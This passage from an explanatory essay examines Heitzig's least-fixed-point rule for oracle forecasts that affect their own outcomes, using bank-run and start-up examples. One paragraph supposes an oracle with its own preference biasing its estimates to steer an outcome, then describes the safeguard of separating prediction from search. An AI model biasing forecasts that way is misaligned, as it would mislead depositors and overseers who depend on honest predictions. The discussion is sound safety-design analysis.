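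The method is less precise than it could be when a question has only one self-consistent answer. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a baseline of 0.1, Heitzig's rule gives "0.1 to 0.4", although 0.4 alone would be exactly right.

The construction also works for questions with more than two outcomes. If the bank question has three outcomes, the report is a region of the triangle of possible forecasts. When the reaction follows a straight-line formula, this region is the smallest closed one without dents that contains the baseline and every later correction. Its shape depends on the path of the corrections, which may spiral inwards, zigzag or move slowly along a narrow strip. To make the calculation finish, Heitzig restricts reports to a finite family of shapes, much like rounding an interval to two decimal places. The rounding is always outwards, so the report is never more precise than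 the exact answer.

### A start-up with three equilibria

Heitzig's main worked example shows what can go wrong when the no-overshoot condition fails. A founder asks an oracle for the chance that a start-up will succeed, and the answer affects how the founder behaves. Single-number forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, and the baseline is 0.4. If the oracle gives a range, the founder responds to its midpoint, but a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 0.4.

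The basic rule gives a set containing every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus sparse separate points that include 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The set leaves out both hopeful equilibria, 0.8 and 0.9. The equilibrium at 0.8 repels nearby forecasts, as 0.6 does for the bank, and the baseline of 0.4 is below it, so corrections that start at the baseline fall towards 0.1.

A second version of the rule, which Heitzig calls even-handed, starts from the baseline and all the self-consistent single numbers instead of from nothing. The answer is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains them. For the start-up, that set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. The founder learns from this that success is possible, but the interval excludes very little.

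### Kripke's least fixed point and this one

Both constructions start with nothing and grow until another step would change nothing, but they add different things. Kripke's process gives truth values to more and more sentences, so his least fixed point makes the fewest commitments of any fixed point. Heitzig's process admits more and more probabilities. A report that admits more probabilities rules out less, so the least set is the most specific strongly self-consistent answer. Heitzig calls it the least committal, which fits the order of the steps but not how much the report tells a reader.

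A closer counterpart to Kripke's starting point would be the report "0 to 1", which leaves everything open. The construction can then run downwards, discarding values that no reading of the report could produce. For the newspaper's bank, with depositors who respond to midpoints, the first step leaves roughly 0.08 to 0.95, and later steps narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.9. This is the greatest fixed point among intervals, and it is the same for baselines of 0.3 and 0.7. Applying Kripke's caution to the bank would therefore give a report that does not distinguish a fairly safe bank from one in serious danger.

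### Where choices remain

Somebody has to supply a reaction map, a kind of set and a version of the rule. The answer then follows by calculation, and anyone can check it, so Heitzig's claim that the rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose is true of this last step.

The designers choose the kind of set and the version of the rule. For the start-up, the basic rule gives a fractured set if any closed set is allowed and "0.1 to 0.4" if the report must be an interval, while the even-handed rule gives "0.1 to 0.9". The choice can change the outcome. If a bank has a baseline of 0.3 and its depositors respond to midpoints, the basic report, "0.1 to 0.3", makes the chance of a run 0.158, and the even-handed report, "0.1 to 0.9", makes it 0.476. For a bank with a baseline of 0.7, the even-handed report lowers the chance from 0.821 to 0.476. Heitzig accepts that the choice between the versions is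 substantive and leaves open which is better. Having the designers choose is still better than letting the oracle choose, because they decide once, in public, and cannot tailor the decision to a particular bank.

They must also decide what counts as giving no answer, because the baseline depends on how depositors interpret a missing forecast. The rule is very sensitive to the baseline near 0.6. An estimate of 0.59 produces the report "0.1 to 0.59", while 0.61 produces "0.61 to 0.9".

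The most serious gap is that the oracle has to estimate the reaction map. To arrive at "0.1 to 0.3", it has to predict how depositors would react to a plain 0.3, a plain 0.246 and many other reports that the newspaper will never print. Only the printed report can be checked against an outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, and it resembles the difficulty with conditional forecasts about options that nobody takes.

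Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the outcome. For a bank with a baseline of 0.55, the correct report is "0.1 to 0.55", and if depositors respond to the midpoint, the chance of a run is about 0.27. If the oracle overestimates every reaction to a printed forecast by two percentage points, its corrections climb instead of falling, and it reports "0.55 to 0.95". The chance of a run is then about 0.77. Both outcomes are inside the printed range, so a newspaper that checked only its ranges would miss the error.

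An oracle with a preference about the bank could exploit this by biasing its estimates. Heitzig guards against this by separating prediction from search, as the Scientist AI does. One network predicts the chance of a run for each hypothetical report, and separate code searches for the least fixed point. As long as no learning signal passes back through the search, training never rewards the network for the answer the search reaches. This removes the incentive to bias the estimates, but the untested ones may still be inaccurate.

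The separation also lets developers use an ordinary proper scoring rule, because the network predicts single probabilities. Scoring sets would be harder. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, each possible report has a range of expected scores, and often no report is best for every probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute earlier impossibility results for scoring sets to this indecision. They propose that the forecast's user tell the forecaster how likely the user is to apply each of several methods for turning a set into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst. Choosing among those methods at random when scoring can then make an honest set strictly the best report.

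### Acting on a range

A depositor who reads a range still has to decide what to do. Suppose withdrawing early costs $25 in lost interest, and staying costs $100 if there is a run. Withdrawing is then better if the chance of a run is above 0.25. If the range is 0.7 to 0.9, every member of the imaginary committee would vote to withdraw, but if it is 0.1 to 0.3, they would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the options as incomparable when the members disagree, and many theorists regard this as an honest description of the situation rather than a fault.

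The depositor still needs a further rule to decide whether to withdraw. Depositors who plan for the worst will withdraw, and those who go by the midpoint will stay. If most plan for the worst, they treat the report as a forecast of 0.3, and the chance of a run is 0.246. If most go by the midpoint, the chance is 0.158. The oracle no longer has a choice, but part of that choice has passed to the readers and to anyone who can influence how they read the report. For example, a newspaper that printed "prepare for the worst" beside the range would raise the risk of a run.

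Wide ranges can also lead to poor combinations of decisions. Suppose a reader sees the answer "0.1 to 0.9" and is then offered two bets in turn. One wins $15 if there is no run and loses $10 if there is, and the other does the reverse. Neither bet is clearly better than refusing, so the reader might turn down both, although accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. The philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets like this to argue against imprecise probabilities altogether. Critics replied that some decision rules forbid refusing both bets, and others defended rules that allow refusing both.

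Readers could also mistake a narrow range for a sign of safety. A bank with a baseline of 0.1 gets a report of exactly 0.1, because the baseline is a fixed point. The report looks as firm as a forecast about a comet, but a rumour that the true figure was 0.9 could still come true. The range covers only what can happen when people read the report, not what could happen after other announcements.

### Systems that must release one number

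Some systems can't answer with a range. Bengio and colleagues have their scaffold release one self-consistent answer, selected by audited criteria. Heitzig proposes replacing those criteria with the least fixed point, but acknowledges that a set doesn't fit where the scaffold needs a single answer.

A further rule could reduce the interval to a single number. The midpoint would be inaccurate, since printing 0.2 for the bank with a baseline of 0.3 makes the chance of a run 0.158. The end of the interval that is a fixed point would be exactly right once printed. But for a bank with a baseline of 0.7, that end is 0.9, and printing it raises the chance of a run by 20 percentage points. A criterion that minimised predicted harm would print 0.1. Heitzig's rule is deliberately neutral between outcomes, so it can't favour the bank's survival. When nearly everyone agrees which outcome is worse, as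 with a bank run, it seems better to choose the number by a published preference for less harm. Neutrality is more attractive for an election, where any preference written into the oracle would favour one side.

Heitzig also suggests using sets inside the Scientist AI's guardrail, where no reader has to interpret them. Given a range of harm estimates, the guardrail could release an answer if the whole range is below its limit, withhold it if the whole range is above, and refer it to a person if the limit falls within the range. With a limit of 0.2, an answer with harm estimates from 0.1 to 0.3 would go to a person.
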